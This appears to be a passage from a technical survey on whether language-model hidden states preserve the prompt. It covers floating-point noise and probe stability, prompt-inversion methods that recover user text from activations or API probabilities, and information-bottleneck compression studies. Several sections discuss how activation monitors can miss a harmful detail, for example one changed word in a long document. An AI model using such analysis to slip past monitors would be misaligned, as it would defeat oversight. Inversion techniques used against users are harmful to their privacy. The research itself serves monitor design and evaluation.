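They then measured the effect in Gemma 7B, an open model from Google. They asked it how many ones a sequence contained and compared its last-layer states for sequences that differed by a single extra one. At about 50 digits, the difference was close to the smallest that the number format could represent. When the earlier digits varied, the states still converged as the sequence grew, but more slowly. In a similar test of copying a string of ones, adding a comma after every third digit kept the states well apart.

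If the states for n and n + 1 ones become identical, the model must give the same answer to both and be wrong about at least one. Consistent with this, Gemini 1.5 counted less accurately as sequences grew. But it often answered "100" for sequences of around that length or longer, which looks more like guessing a familiar number than confusing n with n + 1. Barbero and colleagues also point out that attention weights sum to one, which makes it hard for a model to track length. They had no access to Gemini's hidden states, so they could not determine from the counting errors how much of the problem comes from collapse.

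In a copying test, the researchers gave Gemini a row of ones ending in a zero and asked for the last digit. Gemini began to answer "one" when the row reached about 300 digits. It did much better when the zero came first and they asked for the first digit. A hint to check carefully also helped a lot, so at least some information about the zero was still available to the model. The theorem does not cover this case, because the sequence contains a single changed digit, not a repeated final token, and the question comes after the sequence.

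### Small changes to long prompts

In *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, Pasten, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) prove a result for a much wider range of changes. For any tolerance ε, there is a fraction δ such that if two prompts have the same length, end in the same token, and differ in at most a fraction δ of their tokens, the model's next-token probabilities differ by at most ε. δ depends on the model and on ε, but not on the length of the prompt. If δ were 0.1%, for example, one changed token would be within the limit in any prompt of 1,000 tokens or more.

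This is hard to prove because an early token can influence every later position. The proof therefore tracks whether the two prompts' vectors stay close at the last position and at most other positions through the layers. A changed token near the start can strongly affect the first few positions after it. Further along, each position averages over so many unchanged tokens that the effect becomes small. The two prompts' last-position vectors therefore stay close at every layer as well as at the output.

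The result requires the vectors that encode positional information to stay within fixed limits, as they do in rotary encoding, but the information does not have to fade with distance. The result does not cover models that sharpen their attention as the prompt gets longer. Strictly speaking, it also excludes Barbero's original pairs, because their lengths differ by one.

The result gives no value for δ, which may be tiny in practice. Attention can be uneven. If a head gives one token a score 10 higher than all the others, softmax gives that token e^10 ≈ 22,000 times the weight of each other token. The token then receives about 96% of the attention in a prompt of 1,000 tokens and still about 18% in one of 100,000. A distinctive word can therefore keep its influence in very long prompts, whereas identical digits differ only in position.

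Pasten and colleagues tested several models on a row of 190 zeros and on versions with a few digits changed. Changing one digit did not alter any model's prediction in any of 100 trials. Changes had the most effect near the end of the row and almost none near the start. They also ran a more practical test with pairs of Python functions that differed by one token, which introduced a syntax error in one of the two. Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave different answers for the two functions in only 21% of the pairs, and Microsoft's Phi-4 did so in none.

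These tests measure the models' answers, not their hidden states, so a model might respond identically to both functions because it cannot recognise the error, even if the two states are far apart. For an activation monitor, the theorem matters more than these tests. If one changed word in a long document makes a request harmful, the last-token state may move only slightly, and a probe that reads only that state must detect that small change. The changed word's own row still starts from a different embedding, however long the document is.

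### Numerical noise compared with the margin

On real hardware, the hidden state depends on the order in which the computer adds numbers, as well as on the model and the prompt, which are all we have considered so far. Floating-point addition can give slightly different results in different orders, and a graphics processor may change the order depending on the batch size, which is the number of prompts it handles at once. The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different hidden states from one run to the next.

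In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) measured this noise in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B at batch sizes of 4, 8 and 16. In bf16, changing only the batch size moved the state at the last prompt token by between 0.5% and 1.3% of its length, depending on the model. In fp16 the movement was about eight times smaller, as expected from its three extra bits of precision. With 32-bit numbers, the Llama and Qwen states were almost always bit-for-bit identical across batch sizes. Relative to the length of the states, the noise was only about 1.6 times larger in the deeper layers than in the third.

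In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) compared bf16 with fp16 in TinyLlama, a 22-layer model with 1.1 billion parameters. On 100 maths problems, the distance between the bf16 and fp16 versions of a state grew from layer to layer and averaged about 1.0 to 1.1 at layer 21. The relative gap at the final token was 1.05%, similar to Khatri's figures. The absolute distance can grow this much while the relative noise hardly changes, because the state vectors usually get longer with depth.

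A distance of 1.0 is larger than the 0.620 that Nikolaou and colleagues found between the closest last-layer states in Llama-3.1-8B. But the two figures come from different models, whose states can differ greatly in length, so we can't conclude that noise exceeds the margin.

Comparing relative distances is fairer, though still rough. In the small GPT-2 that von Strauss trained, the closest one percent of prompts had neighbours at about a fifth of the average state length. Noise of 1% is well below half that distance, but it could still confuse the very closest pairs. Khatri's median for Llama-3.1-8B was 1.3%, which would equal the minimum distance of 0.620 if the model's last-layer states were about 48 units long. The closest pairs in that model differed only in their final newlines, so confusing them would rarely matter to a monitor.

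Noise larger than half the margin can confuse two prompts only if it pushes one prompt's state far enough towards the other's. If noise of length 1.0 were spread evenly over TinyLlama's 2,048 dimensions, it would typically move a state only about 0.02 towards any given other state. Khatri found that real noise is less even and is strongest in the directions in which the states vary most. To determine whether noise confuses prompts in practice, researchers would need to measure noise and margin on the same model, layer and prompts.

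Limited range can destroy far more information than rounding. The largest number fp16 can represent is 65,504, and some of Gemma-3-4B's activations exceed it. When Khatri ran the model in fp16, every state saved from the three deeper layers contained only invalid values, whatever the prompt, so a monitor reading any of those layers would have received no information.

### How noise changes probe scores

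Khatri trained 768 probes to classify film reviews as positive or negative, or text messages as spam or not. Each probe was trained under one combination of batch size and number format, then tested on the same texts under the others. When probes read the last prompt token, their accuracy changed by at most 0.47 percentage points.

Accuracy can hide individual changes, because a new error on one text can cancel a correction on another. Khatri therefore also counted how often a probe's classification of the same text changed between two runs. It changed in 0.076% of cases at the last prompt token and in 2.76% by the twentieth generated token.

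| Difference between the two runs | Different token at position 20 | Verdict changed at last prompt token | Verdict changed at generated token 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size, 32-bit | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Batch size, fp16 | 3.6% | 0.018% | 0.63% |
| Batch size, bf16 | 25.1% | 0.143% | 3.63% |
| 32-bit or bf16 | 31.7% | 0.117% | 4.37% |

Most of the later changes in verdict arose because the two runs had produced different text. At the twentieth token, verdicts changed in 12.9% of cases where the generated tokens had diverged, but in only 0.15% where they matched at every position Khatri checked. A small numerical difference can change which token has the highest score, and the model then continues from different text. Because the probe is then applied to different text, a different verdict is not necessarily a mistake.

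Du and colleagues found the same mechanism in TinyLlama, where 59% of the maths problems led to different outputs in bf16 and fp16. The numerical error in the hidden states was about the same size whether or not the outputs diverged, but the gap between the two highest logits averaged 0.04 where they diverged and 5.7 in comparable cases where they agreed. An error of a given size changes a decision only when the options are already close. This also helps explain why, when only the batch size was changed in bf16, the model's first token changed about 15 times as often as a probe's classification of the same hidden states. A probe has two options, often with a clear gap between them, while the model chooses among more than 100,000 tokens, several of which may be nearly tied.

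Noise hardly affected how the probes ranked texts. AUROC changed by at most 0.05 percentage points, and verdicts switched about equally often in each direction. At a threshold that flags 1% of negative examples, the share of positive examples caught changed by at most 0.34 points. But sentiment and spam are fairly easy to classify. Khatri expects probes for dangerous requests to be more sensitive to noise, because they have to separate harder cases at low false-alarm rates. The batches were also small compared with those in commercial services.

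A monitor that reads only the prompt can therefore probably tolerate changes in batch size and number format. For monitors that read generated text, Khatri recommends either using software that gives the same result at every batch size or running the finished text through the model again in a fixed configuration before applying the probe. The second option makes the probe's result for a given text repeatable, although the model might still generate different text from the same prompt.

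## How much of a prompt can be recovered from hidden states

Researchers can directly measure what hidden states retain by trying to reconstruct the prompt from them. The amount recovered ranges from the whole prompt to almost none of it, depending mostly on what information is available. An algorithm can recover the exact prompt from the hidden states of every position at one layer. A trained decoder given only the last-token state recovers about half the words of a short text. Different prompts can be impossible to tell apart from the model's written reply alone.

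### Reading every position

SipIt, an algorithm by Nikolaou and colleagues, recovers a prompt one token at a time from the hidden states at every position in one layer. Since later tokens do not affect earlier hidden states, anyone who has the model and knows the first few tokens can try each possible next token and check which one reproduces the recorded state at that position.

Suppose the vocabulary has three words, "pick", "her" and "lock", with embeddings 1, 2 and 4. Each hidden state is the word's own embedding plus half the sum of the earlier embeddings. The prompt "pick her lock" produces the states 1, 2.5 and 5.5, and SipIt recovers the prompt from them as follows.

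| Position | Recorded state | State if "pick" | State if "her" | State if "lock" | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | pick |
| 2 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 | her |
| 3 | 5.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 5.5 | lock |

With a three-word vocabulary, recovering a three-word prompt this way takes at most nine checks, although there are 27 possible prompts. In general, a prompt of T tokens from a vocabulary of |V| tokens takes at most T × |V| checks. A 20-token prompt for GPT-2 needs at most about a million checks, while the number of possible prompts is about 10⁹⁴.

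The last state alone would not identify the prompt in this example, because "her pick lock" also ends in 5.5. The injectivity theorem implies that such collisions are very unlikely in a real model. But someone with only the last state still can't confirm the first word before moving on to the second.

SipIt also tolerates errors smaller than half the margin among prompts that share the true prefix and differ only in the next token. In the example, the candidate states are always at least 1 apart, so SipIt tolerates errors below 0.5. This condition is easier to meet than one based on the margin between all possible prompts, because it only involves prompts with the same prefix.

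Trying tokens in random order is slow, so SipIt uses gradients to choose promising candidates first. Nikolaou and colleagues tested it on GPT-2 Small with 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, 90 of them meaningful sentences and 10 random strings. SipIt recovered every token, in 28 seconds on average. Random order also succeeded but took about 65 minutes. An earlier gradient method, HardPrompts, took even longer and recovered none of the prompts.

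SipIt was just as accurate on 50 ten-token prompts in versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B compressed to 4 bits. It tried about 0.2% of each vocabulary on average and took 112 seconds for Mistral and 549 for Llama, whose vocabulary is four times larger. Nikolaou and colleagues present this as a test of robustness to noise, but it involved little noise if the search used the same compressed model that had produced the states, because its candidate states would then contain the same compression errors.

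On GPT-2 Small prompts of 20 to 200 tokens, recovery took only slightly longer from the last layer than from the first. Each check takes more computation at a deeper layer, but early layers probably need more search steps. *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2025) covers attacks on internal states with longer inputs, up to 4,112 tokens, and much larger models, up to 70 billion parameters.

### Where a gradient search goes wrong

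Słowikowski and Majewski studied a slower method that shows how recovery can fail even when the information is present. SipIt tests a real token at every search step, while their method adjusts a vector, which need not be any token's embedding, until the model's last-layer state is close to the recorded one. It then runs the model on the tokens whose embeddings are nearest to that vector, one at a time. It accepts the first token that reproduces the recorded state, or the nearest one if none does.

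With 1,000 search steps and 2,000 candidate tokens per position, the method recovered 66.9% of ten-token web texts exactly from GPT-2 Small. With 2,000 steps and 10,000 candidates, it recovered 97.5%. Słowikowski and Majewski credit the wider choice of candidates, but the extra steps must also have helped, since doubling the steps alone raised exact recovery to about 84%.

Of the 542 wrong tokens in the first setting, 417 began a new word. The most frequent errors involved "the", the comma, "and" and "of". The researchers explain that the embeddings of common words lie close together, so a small remaining error can lead to the wrong neighbour. They found that names, technical terms and digits were almost always recovered correctly. However, the error figures are counts, not rates, so common words would appear often simply because they are common.

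These errors come from the search, not from missing information. On 100 of the same prompts, SipIt recovered everything and was about 47 times faster than the more accurate setting, which got 96% right.

Anyone with the model can check a recovered prompt without having the original, by running the model on it and comparing the resulting hidden states with the ones it was recovered from. For correct recoveries, the states matched almost to the limit of floating-point precision. After a wrong token, the mismatch jumped, and by the end of the prompt the total error was about ten orders of magnitude larger than for a correct recovery.

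### Reading one last-token state

Many probes read only the last-token state. Nikolaou and colleagues leave efficient recovery from that state alone to future work. In principle, one could run every possible 16-token prompt and look for a match, but Llama 3's vocabulary allows more than 10⁸¹ of them. With the hidden states of all 16 tokens, about two million checks are enough.

In *Rep2Text*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2025) trained a decoder to reconstruct the text from the last-token hidden state alone, without any search. A small two-layer network, the adapter, converts this state into 16 vectors that a second language model takes as input in place of token embeddings and uses to write the reconstruction. The researchers trained only the adapter, on 640,000 Wikipedia passages of 16 tokens paired with their last-token states, and tested it on 1,000 other passages.

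The table shows the results for each model's best layer. Word overlap (ROUGE-1) measures shared words regardless of order, and pair overlap (ROUGE-2) measures shared pairs of adjacent words. GPT-4.1-mini scored how well each reconstruction kept the sentence structure and the topic. All scores run from 0 to 1.

| Model | Best layer | Word overlap | Pair overlap | Structure | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
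| Gemma-7B | 26 of 28 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| Mistral-7B | 15 of 32 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10 of 32 | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.91 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9 of 28 | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.89 |

The decoder recovers roughly half the words and usually the topic. Its errors often look plausible. It reconstructed a passage about films submitted to the 37th Academy Awards as one about the 80th, with 14 films instead of 18. In another case, it kept the format of a page listing people who share a name, but changed the name.

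To test whether the decoder was just writing typical Wikipedia sentences, Zhao and colleagues also trained it on states paired with unrelated passages. A related overlap score, based on the longest shared sequence of words, fell from 0.47 to 0.08.

In Llama-3.1-8B, structure was easiest to recover at layer 10, where its score was 0.66, but the score fell to 0.53 by layer 30. The topic score stayed at 0.91 from layer 10 to layer 20 and was still 0.88 at layer 30. Names and other entities were easiest to recover at layer 15. Mistral-7B showed a similar pattern, but in Gemma-7B every measure was highest at layer 26. Developers therefore have to test each model to find its best layer.

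Longer texts were harder to recover. The researchers trained a separate adapter for each length, using layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B for texts of up to 64 tokens and layer 10 of Llama-3.2-3B for longer texts.

| Text length in tokens | Word overlap | Pair overlap | Structure | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| 16 | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.91 |
| 32 | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.57 | 0.86 |
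| 64 | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.49 | 0.82 |
| 128 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.37 | 0.72 |
| 256 | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.36 | 0.68 |

Word overlap stops falling at 0.30, but this probably overstates how much of the prompt is recovered, because any two long English passages share many common words. Word-pair overlap is more informative, and it is close to zero by 256 tokens.

### Why partial recovery is compatible with injectivity

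The passages about the 37th and the 80th Academy Awards almost certainly have different last-token states, but 640,000 examples may not be enough for a decoder to learn which state belongs to which passage. Rep2Text also never runs the original model on its reconstruction, so it cannot detect when the reconstruction produces a different state. Its errors therefore reflect the decoder's failure to recover information from the state, and its scores are a lower bound on the information the state contains.

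Better training raises that limit somewhat. Scores improved as the training set grew from 10,000 to 640,000 passages, though by less each time. Training the second language model as well added 0.03 to word overlap. A larger decoder did not help. On Mistral's states, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.51 and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.52.

The vector's training objective probably matters too. Text-embedding models, which search engines use to compare documents, learn to represent a whole text in one vector. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023) introduced Vec2Text, which guesses the text behind such a vector, embeds the guess and repeatedly corrects it. According to *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (2026), Vec2Text's best setting recovered 92% of 32-token inputs exactly. When Zhao and colleagues adapted Vec2Text to Mistral's last-token states,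 the corrections did not help, and it reached a word overlap of only 0.38 on texts of the same length, compared with 0.41 for Rep2Text. A language model's last-token state only has to support predicting what comes next, which may not require the exact wording of the earlier text.

Recovering the prompt is also harder when a monitor reads a single state late in a long answer, possibly thousands of tokens after the prompt. In *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, Xiang (2026) appended the same text to two different prompts and measured how quickly their hidden states converged. The difference shrank roughly as t^(−α), where t is the distance from the prompt in tokens. Beyond the first layers of trained models, α was about 0.55 to 0.7, so a tenfold increase in distance reduced the difference by a factor of about 3.5 to 5. The variation caused by different continuations stayed about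 the same size, so it increasingly obscured the differences between prompts.

Xiang attributes the decline mainly to the dilution of attention in long contexts. Later tokens can relay information from the prompt, but training weakens this relay. The experiments used unrelated Wikipedia passages as continuations, which rarely require the prompt to predict. A model answering a question may retain more of the prompt, and its answer also carries information about the question. The hidden states at the prompt's positions do not change as the answer grows, so a monitor that stores them avoids the decline.

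### From next-token probabilities to text alone

Someone using a model through an API normally has no access to hidden states. But if the API reveals enough next-token probabilities, it reveals almost as much as the final last-token state. Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, show why. Let h be the last-token state after the final normalisation, and wᵢ the learned vector that turns it into the logit for token i. Softmax changes all the logits by the same amount before taking exponentials, so that amount cancels when we compare two tokens:

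log pᵢ − log pⱼ = (wᵢ − wⱼ) · h.

If h has D entries, comparing the probabilities of D tokens with that of one reference token gives D linear equations, which determine h unless some are redundant. An attacker who does not know the vectors wᵢ still gets a linearly transformed copy of h, which is enough to train a decoder. Recovering a prompt from one full set of probabilities is therefore the same problem as recovering it from h.

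In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) were the first to train a decoder to recover prompts from next-token probabilities. Using about two million instructions of at most 64 tokens each, they recovered 27% of test prompts exactly from Llama 2 7B. Much of the information about earlier words was in the probabilities of unlikely tokens. Nazir and colleagues used the compressed form of the probabilities and got nearly the same result from one generation step, with 27.0% for Llama 2 and 24.3% for its chat version.

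They then gave the decoder probabilities from several steps of the answer, since some details of the prompt may affect only later parts of the answer. With 64 steps, exact recovery for Llama 2 Chat rose to 51.1%. On a different set of prompts, written to test helpfulness and harmlessness, it rose from 1.5% with a single step to only 13.0%. The decoder therefore works much better on prompts like those in its training data.

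*GPT, But Backwards* (Skapars, Manino and colleagues, 2025) replaced the trained decoder with a search algorithm called SODA. SODA starts with a mixture of all vocabulary tokens at each position and uses gradients to adjust the mixtures until the model's output matches the target. This requires the model's weights. With the full logits for one output token, SODA recovered 79.5% of random inputs of up to ten tokens in TinyStories-33M, a very small model. The next-best method recovered 19.7%, and a trained decoder recovered 3.9%.

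Exact recovery fell sharply as inputs got longer. In TinyStories-33M, it was 98.5% for five-token inputs but 13.6% for ten-token inputs. In Qwen-2.5-3B, it was 42.4% for five tokens and 0.4% for eight. Ordinary text was easier to recover than random tokens, and with several restarts SODA recovered ordinary inputs of up to 17 tokens.

Whenever SODA found an input that reproduced the logits exactly, that input was the original, which is consistent with the injectivity theorem. SODA fails on longer inputs because it cannot find the right prompt, not because several prompts reproduce the logits. SODA and Rep2Text suggest that the last-token state uniquely identifies a short prompt, but that finding it quickly gets harder as prompts get longer.

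Much more information is lost when only the generated text is available. Skapars and colleagues tested SODA on inputs of up to three tokens, with the model always choosing its most likely next token. SODA recovered 99.9% of inputs from the full logits of one output token, but only 16.7% from the text of 100 output tokens. Many prompts produce the same text. For example, "Paris" answers both "What is the capital of France?" and "Where is the Louvre?".

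Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026), in *PTP*, look for prompts that would produce a response similar to the observed one, whether or not they match the original prompt. They generate text with the target model, reverse its token order and train a new model to predict each preceding token. After brief training on real prompts and responses, the new model reads a response backwards and writes a possible prompt. Repeated sampling gives several candidates. An attacker can collect many replies to a fixed system prompt, as *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) assumes, but usually has only one reply to another user's prompt.

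### How many tokens one vector can hold

The last-token state is more than large enough to hold a short prompt. A hidden state in Llama-3.1-8B has 65,536 bits, and a sixteen-token prompt needs at most about 272 of them.

In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) measured how much of a vector's capacity a model can use. They placed one vector before a text and kept the model's weights fixed. They then adjusted the vector by gradient descent until the model predicted at least 99% of the text's tokens correctly, each time given the true preceding tokens. For Llama-3.1-8B, one vector was enough for a passage of 1,568 tokens from a book, or 792 tokens of random words.

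Books are easier to recover because the model can predict many of their words without the vector, so Kuratov and colleagues also measured how much the vector reduced the model's uncertainty. The reduction was about the same for old books, recent fan fiction and random words, so the limit depends on how unpredictable a text is rather than on its length. On random words, the vector added 623 correct tokens on average, about a sixth of the theoretical maximum of 3,862. Smaller and older models did worse. Pythia-1.4B, for example, recovered only 160 tokens of a book.

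This capacity is weak evidence of how much a last-token state stores in ordinary use. The researchers optimised a new vector for each text, adjusting it against the known text as many times as needed. A model computes its last-token state in a single pass, and it is trained to predict the next token, not to store the earlier ones. The optimised vector is also an input, so the model can use it at every layer while predicting each token of the text. According to Kuratov and colleagues, systems that compress text into vectors without this separate optimisation can usually store no more than about ten tokens per vector if the text must be reproduced exactly.

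### What this means for monitors

If a monitor with the full hidden matrix misses a dangerous request, SipIt's results make it unlikely that the cause is a loss of the prompt's wording. But SipIt can take hundreds of runs of the model to recover one prompt, while a linear probe computes only one weighted sum per hidden state.

Storing these activations is also equivalent to storing what users wrote. Nikolaou and colleagues argue that the same data-protection rules should apply to both.

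A monitor that reads only one vector has a much weaker guarantee, because no known method can reliably recover a long prompt from that vector. This may not matter if the monitor only needs the topic, which Rep2Text recovers fairly well. A probe for questions about malware might therefore work well on the last-token state. But a probe could fail if it has to distinguish a company testing its own network from someone attacking another network, because that depends on a detail of the prompt.

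Rep2Text may underestimate how much a monitor could recover from the hidden state at the end of a real request. Its Wikipedia passages stop at arbitrary points, whereas a chat model has to start answering when the user's request ends, so its state at that point may already contain the details needed for the answer. Developers could test this by training a similar decoder on the exact state their monitor reads, using pairs of requests that differ only in the detail that matters. If the decoder can distinguish the two requests in each pair, the detail is available to the monitor, but failure would not prove that the detail is missing.

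## What information-bottleneck studies measure

Researchers can find out what a layer retains by recovering the prompt from it or by estimating the mutual information between the layer and the input. Those who estimate mutual information often report that neural networks compress their input during training, and *Learning Is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) describes large language models as a form of lossy compression. Because of how these studies measure information, their results seem to contradict the injectivity theorem, which implies that two different prompts almost never produce the same hidden state.

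### A trade-off between compression and prediction

Most of this work builds on the information bottleneck, a method that Naftali Tishby and colleagues introduced in 1999. Let X be the input, Y the thing to predict, and Z a representation of the input, such as a hidden state. The method looks for the representation that minimises

I(X;Z) − β I(Y;Z).

The first term is the number of bits that Z carries about the input, and discarding parts of the input lowers it. The second is the number of bits that Z carries about Y. An extra bit about the input is worth keeping only if it adds more than 1/β bits about Y. When β is close to zero, the best representation maps every input to the same point, and when β is very large, it keeps everything that helps to predict Y.

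The four lock prompts from earlier are again equally likely, and Y is whether the prompt mentions picking. Map A, which gives every prompt its own state, carries 2 bits about the input and 1 bit about Y. Map B, which records only the verb, carries 1 bit about each. With β = 2, Map A scores 2 − 2 = 0 and Map B scores 1 − 2 = −1, and the lower score is better. Map B's collisions help here because they remove only the owner of the lock, which is irrelevant to Y. However, a monitor that should flag "pick her lock" and pass "pick my lock" would need information about the owner.

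Tishby and Zaslavsky proposed judging every layer of a network by this standard. They argued that a network must compress its input to generalise to inputs outside its training data. Their argument uses a bound on how far an estimate of I(Y;Z) from n training examples can exceed the true value. The bound is proportional to 2^I(X;Z)/√n, so a layer that retains more about its input needs many more examples for the same bound. They also noted that getting closer to the theoretical optimum requires some randomness between layers, which ordinary networks don't have.

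### Two phases of training

*Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby, 2017) tested these ideas on small networks. The inputs were all 4,096 patterns of 12 binary digits, and the networks learned to sort them into two classes. The layers narrowed from 12 neurons to 2, and the hidden neurons used tanh, an S-shaped function whose output stays between −1 and 1. To estimate information, the researchers divided this range into 30 equal bins, replaced each neuron's output with its bin number, and counted how often each combination of bin numbers occurred.

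For the first few hundred passes over the training data, the layers gained information about the class. Over the next thousands of passes, they lost information about the input. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed this second phase, called compression, to the random fluctuations caused by training on small batches of examples. They believed that compression largely explains why deep networks do not overfit. When they trained on only 5% of the patterns, however, compression also removed much of the information about the class.

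In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2018), Saxe, Bansal and colleagues disputed the general theory. They reproduced the two phases with tanh, but the compression phase disappeared when they used ReLU. Training on all the examples at once produced about as much compression as training on random batches, so batch noise was not the main cause. They found networks that generalised without compressing.

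They attributed the difference to the shape of tanh. Suppose a neuron multiplies its input by a weight w and then applies tanh. The input is equally likely to be −2, −1, 1 or 2. With w = 0.5, the outputs are about −0.76, −0.46, 0.46 and 0.76, which occupy four of the 30 bins. With w = 5, every output is within 0.0001 of −1 or 1, so they occupy only two. As training increases the weight, the estimate falls from 2 bits to 1, even though each input still has a different output. ReLU has no upper limit, so a larger weight spreads positive outputs further apart.

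Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied that their critics had estimated mutual information incorrectly, and showed both phases in a ReLU network. Saxe and colleagues then tried two other estimators and still found no compression with ReLU. *Information Bottleneck* (Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen, 2021) recounts this exchange and lists 21 studies, of which six found a compression phase, six did not, and nine had mixed results.

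### Why the estimate can fall when the information cannot

If a network gives each of finitely many inputs X its own hidden state Z, the state determines the input, so H(X|Z) = 0 and I(X;Z) = H(X). This holds at every injective layer and at every point in training. For the 4,096 equally likely patterns, I(X;Z) is always 12 bits.

Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues raised this objection in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). They pointed out that networks with a strictly increasing activation function such as tanh are injective on discrete inputs for almost all weights, and that the mutual information is infinite for continuous inputs. When they repeated the 2017 measurements with smaller and smaller bins, the estimates approached 12 bits.

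Suppose four equally likely inputs produce the states 0.10, 0.12, 0.80 and 0.83. The exact mutual information is 2 bits because all four states differ. The table shows the estimate for different bin widths, with the first bin starting at zero.

| Bin width | States that share a bin | Estimate of I(X;Z) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | none | 2 bits |
| 0.025 | 0.10 and 0.12 | 1.5 bits |
| 0.5 | 0.10 and 0.12; 0.80 and 0.83 | 1 bit |
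| 1 | all four | 0 bits |

Now suppose that the states were 0.10, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.90 earlier in training. With bins of width 0.25, the estimate was 2 bits then and is 1 bit now. The states have only moved closer together in pairs, but the lower estimate makes the network appear to have compressed its input. Measured compression is therefore a loss of information at the resolution the researcher chose.

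Goldfeld and colleagues call this movement clustering, and found that it tends to bring together inputs of the same class. To test the link between clustering and mutual information, they added a little random noise to every hidden neuron, which makes the true mutual information finite and allows it to change. The mutual information rose when the states spread out and fell when they clustered. They also trained a version of the network whose weights could not grow freely. It showed neither clustering nor compression, yet it classified 98% of test inputs correctly, compared with 97% for the network that compressed.

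In wide layers, the estimate may show no loss of information even with coarse bins. Goldfeld and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits and gave each neuron just two bins. For 10,000 images, the estimate stayed close to its maximum of about 13.3 bits in every layer throughout training. Two images count as merged only if every neuron puts them in the same bin, as with rounding a long hidden state.

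Some networks do lose information, because rounding is part of their computation. Lorenzen and colleagues trained small networks whose neurons could take only a few values, and calculated the mutual information without further binning. The output layer compressed in every experiment. Among the hidden layers, the last one compressed with tanh, but none did with ReLU. Networks with many neurons per layer lost nothing even at low precision. So binning alone does not explain the original finding, but the finding does not hold for deep networks in general. For an activation monitor, the number format and the noise in the hidden states set the relevant resolution, rather than a researcher's choice of 30 bins.

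### Measuring compression in large language models

Binning every entry would take far too much memory for a large language model, whose hidden states have thousands of entries. Conklin and colleagues instead used a "soft entropy" estimator, which works as follows:

1. Scale each hidden state to length one, so that only its direction matters.
2. Calculate its cosine similarity to each of 100 random reference directions.
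3. Apply softmax to turn the similarities into 100 weights that add up to one, with the largest weights on the closest directions.
4. Average these weights over all the hidden states in a layer and calculate the entropy of the result.
5. Do the same for each group of states that share a label, and subtract the average entropy of the groups from the total.

The result is an estimate of the mutual information between the label and the layer. The researchers divided it by log 100, the largest possible entropy, and averaged it across layers to get one number for the whole model.

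This estimate can be low even when the hidden states determine the label. Suppose there are two reference directions and two equally likely labels. States with the first label get weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and states with the second get 0.1 and 0.9. The average weights are 0.5 and 0.5, which have an entropy of 1 bit. The weights for each label have an entropy of about 0.47 bits, so the estimate is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. The exact mutual information is 1 bit, because the weights determine the label.

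For X, Conklin and colleagues labelled each hidden state with the current token alone or with the last two, three or four tokens. Ideally, X would be all the text up to the current token, but most long contexts occur only once in a sample. Y was the same number of tokens after the current one. Most of their estimates used 10,000 texts from C4, a large collection of web pages, with at most 512 tokens of context.

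Conklin and colleagues followed the training of OLMo2 7B, an open model whose developers published intermediate versions. At first, its hidden states gained information about the following tokens. As improvements in prediction slowed, the hidden states began to lose information about the input. When measured with single-token labels, they lost information about the current token but kept what they had about the next one. They lost information about both the preceding and following text when the labels were three or four tokens long. The researchers suggest that longer stretches of the two are so alike that a model cannot easily compress one without the other. Most of the information they measured concerned the current token and the three before it.

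The 32-billion-parameter OLMo2 model followed a similar path. The 1-billion-parameter model also gained information at first, but then compressed little. Size is not the only factor, because a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model did compress, after training on less than a tenth as much text as the small OLMo2 model, while the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model was still gaining information late in training. The researchers suspect that models need more parameters to compress more complex data.

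*How Bidirectionality Helps Language Models Learn Better via Dynamic Bottleneck Estimation* (Kowsher, Prottasha et al., 2025) also reports expansion followed by compression, in language models during fine-tuning. This is weaker evidence that learning naturally has two phases, because the paper's method first rewards information about the input and then gradually shifts the reward to information about the label.

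### Compression and benchmark scores

Conklin and colleagues compared their measures with the average scores of 47 open models on six benchmarks. They call I(Y;Z) divided by I(X;Z) the "optimality" of a model's compression. The table shows the correlations, using single-token labels for the three compression measures.

| Measure | Correlation with average score |
|---|---|
| Information about the input, I(X;Z) | −0.38 |
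| Information about the following token, I(Y;Z) | 0.08 |
| Optimality, I(Y;Z)/I(X;Z) | 0.52 |
| Information about human preferences | 0.76 |

The highest correlation, 0.76, is between benchmark scores and preference information, not compression. To measure preference information, the researchers took prompts with two answers, one of which raters had preferred, and estimated how much the hidden states revealed about which answer was preferred. The raters often preferred the more correct answer, so a model that represents correctness well would probably do well on both this measure and the benchmarks.

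Optimality barely correlated with scores on the instruction-following benchmark (0.07), while preference information correlated at 0.39. The 47 models came from only six families, and models in the same family often share training data and methods, so they provide less evidence than 47 unrelated models would.

### What "optimally compressed" can mean

An optimality of 1 means that the hidden states (Z) carry as many measured bits about the following tokens (Y) as about the preceding ones (X). Conklin and colleagues treat this as an upper limit. If X is the entire context, the limit follows from the data-processing inequality, because the model computes Z from X and so Z cannot contain more information about Y than about X. The researchers acknowledge that the true information-bottleneck limit may be lower, but they could not compute it for vocabularies of more than about 50,000 tokens.

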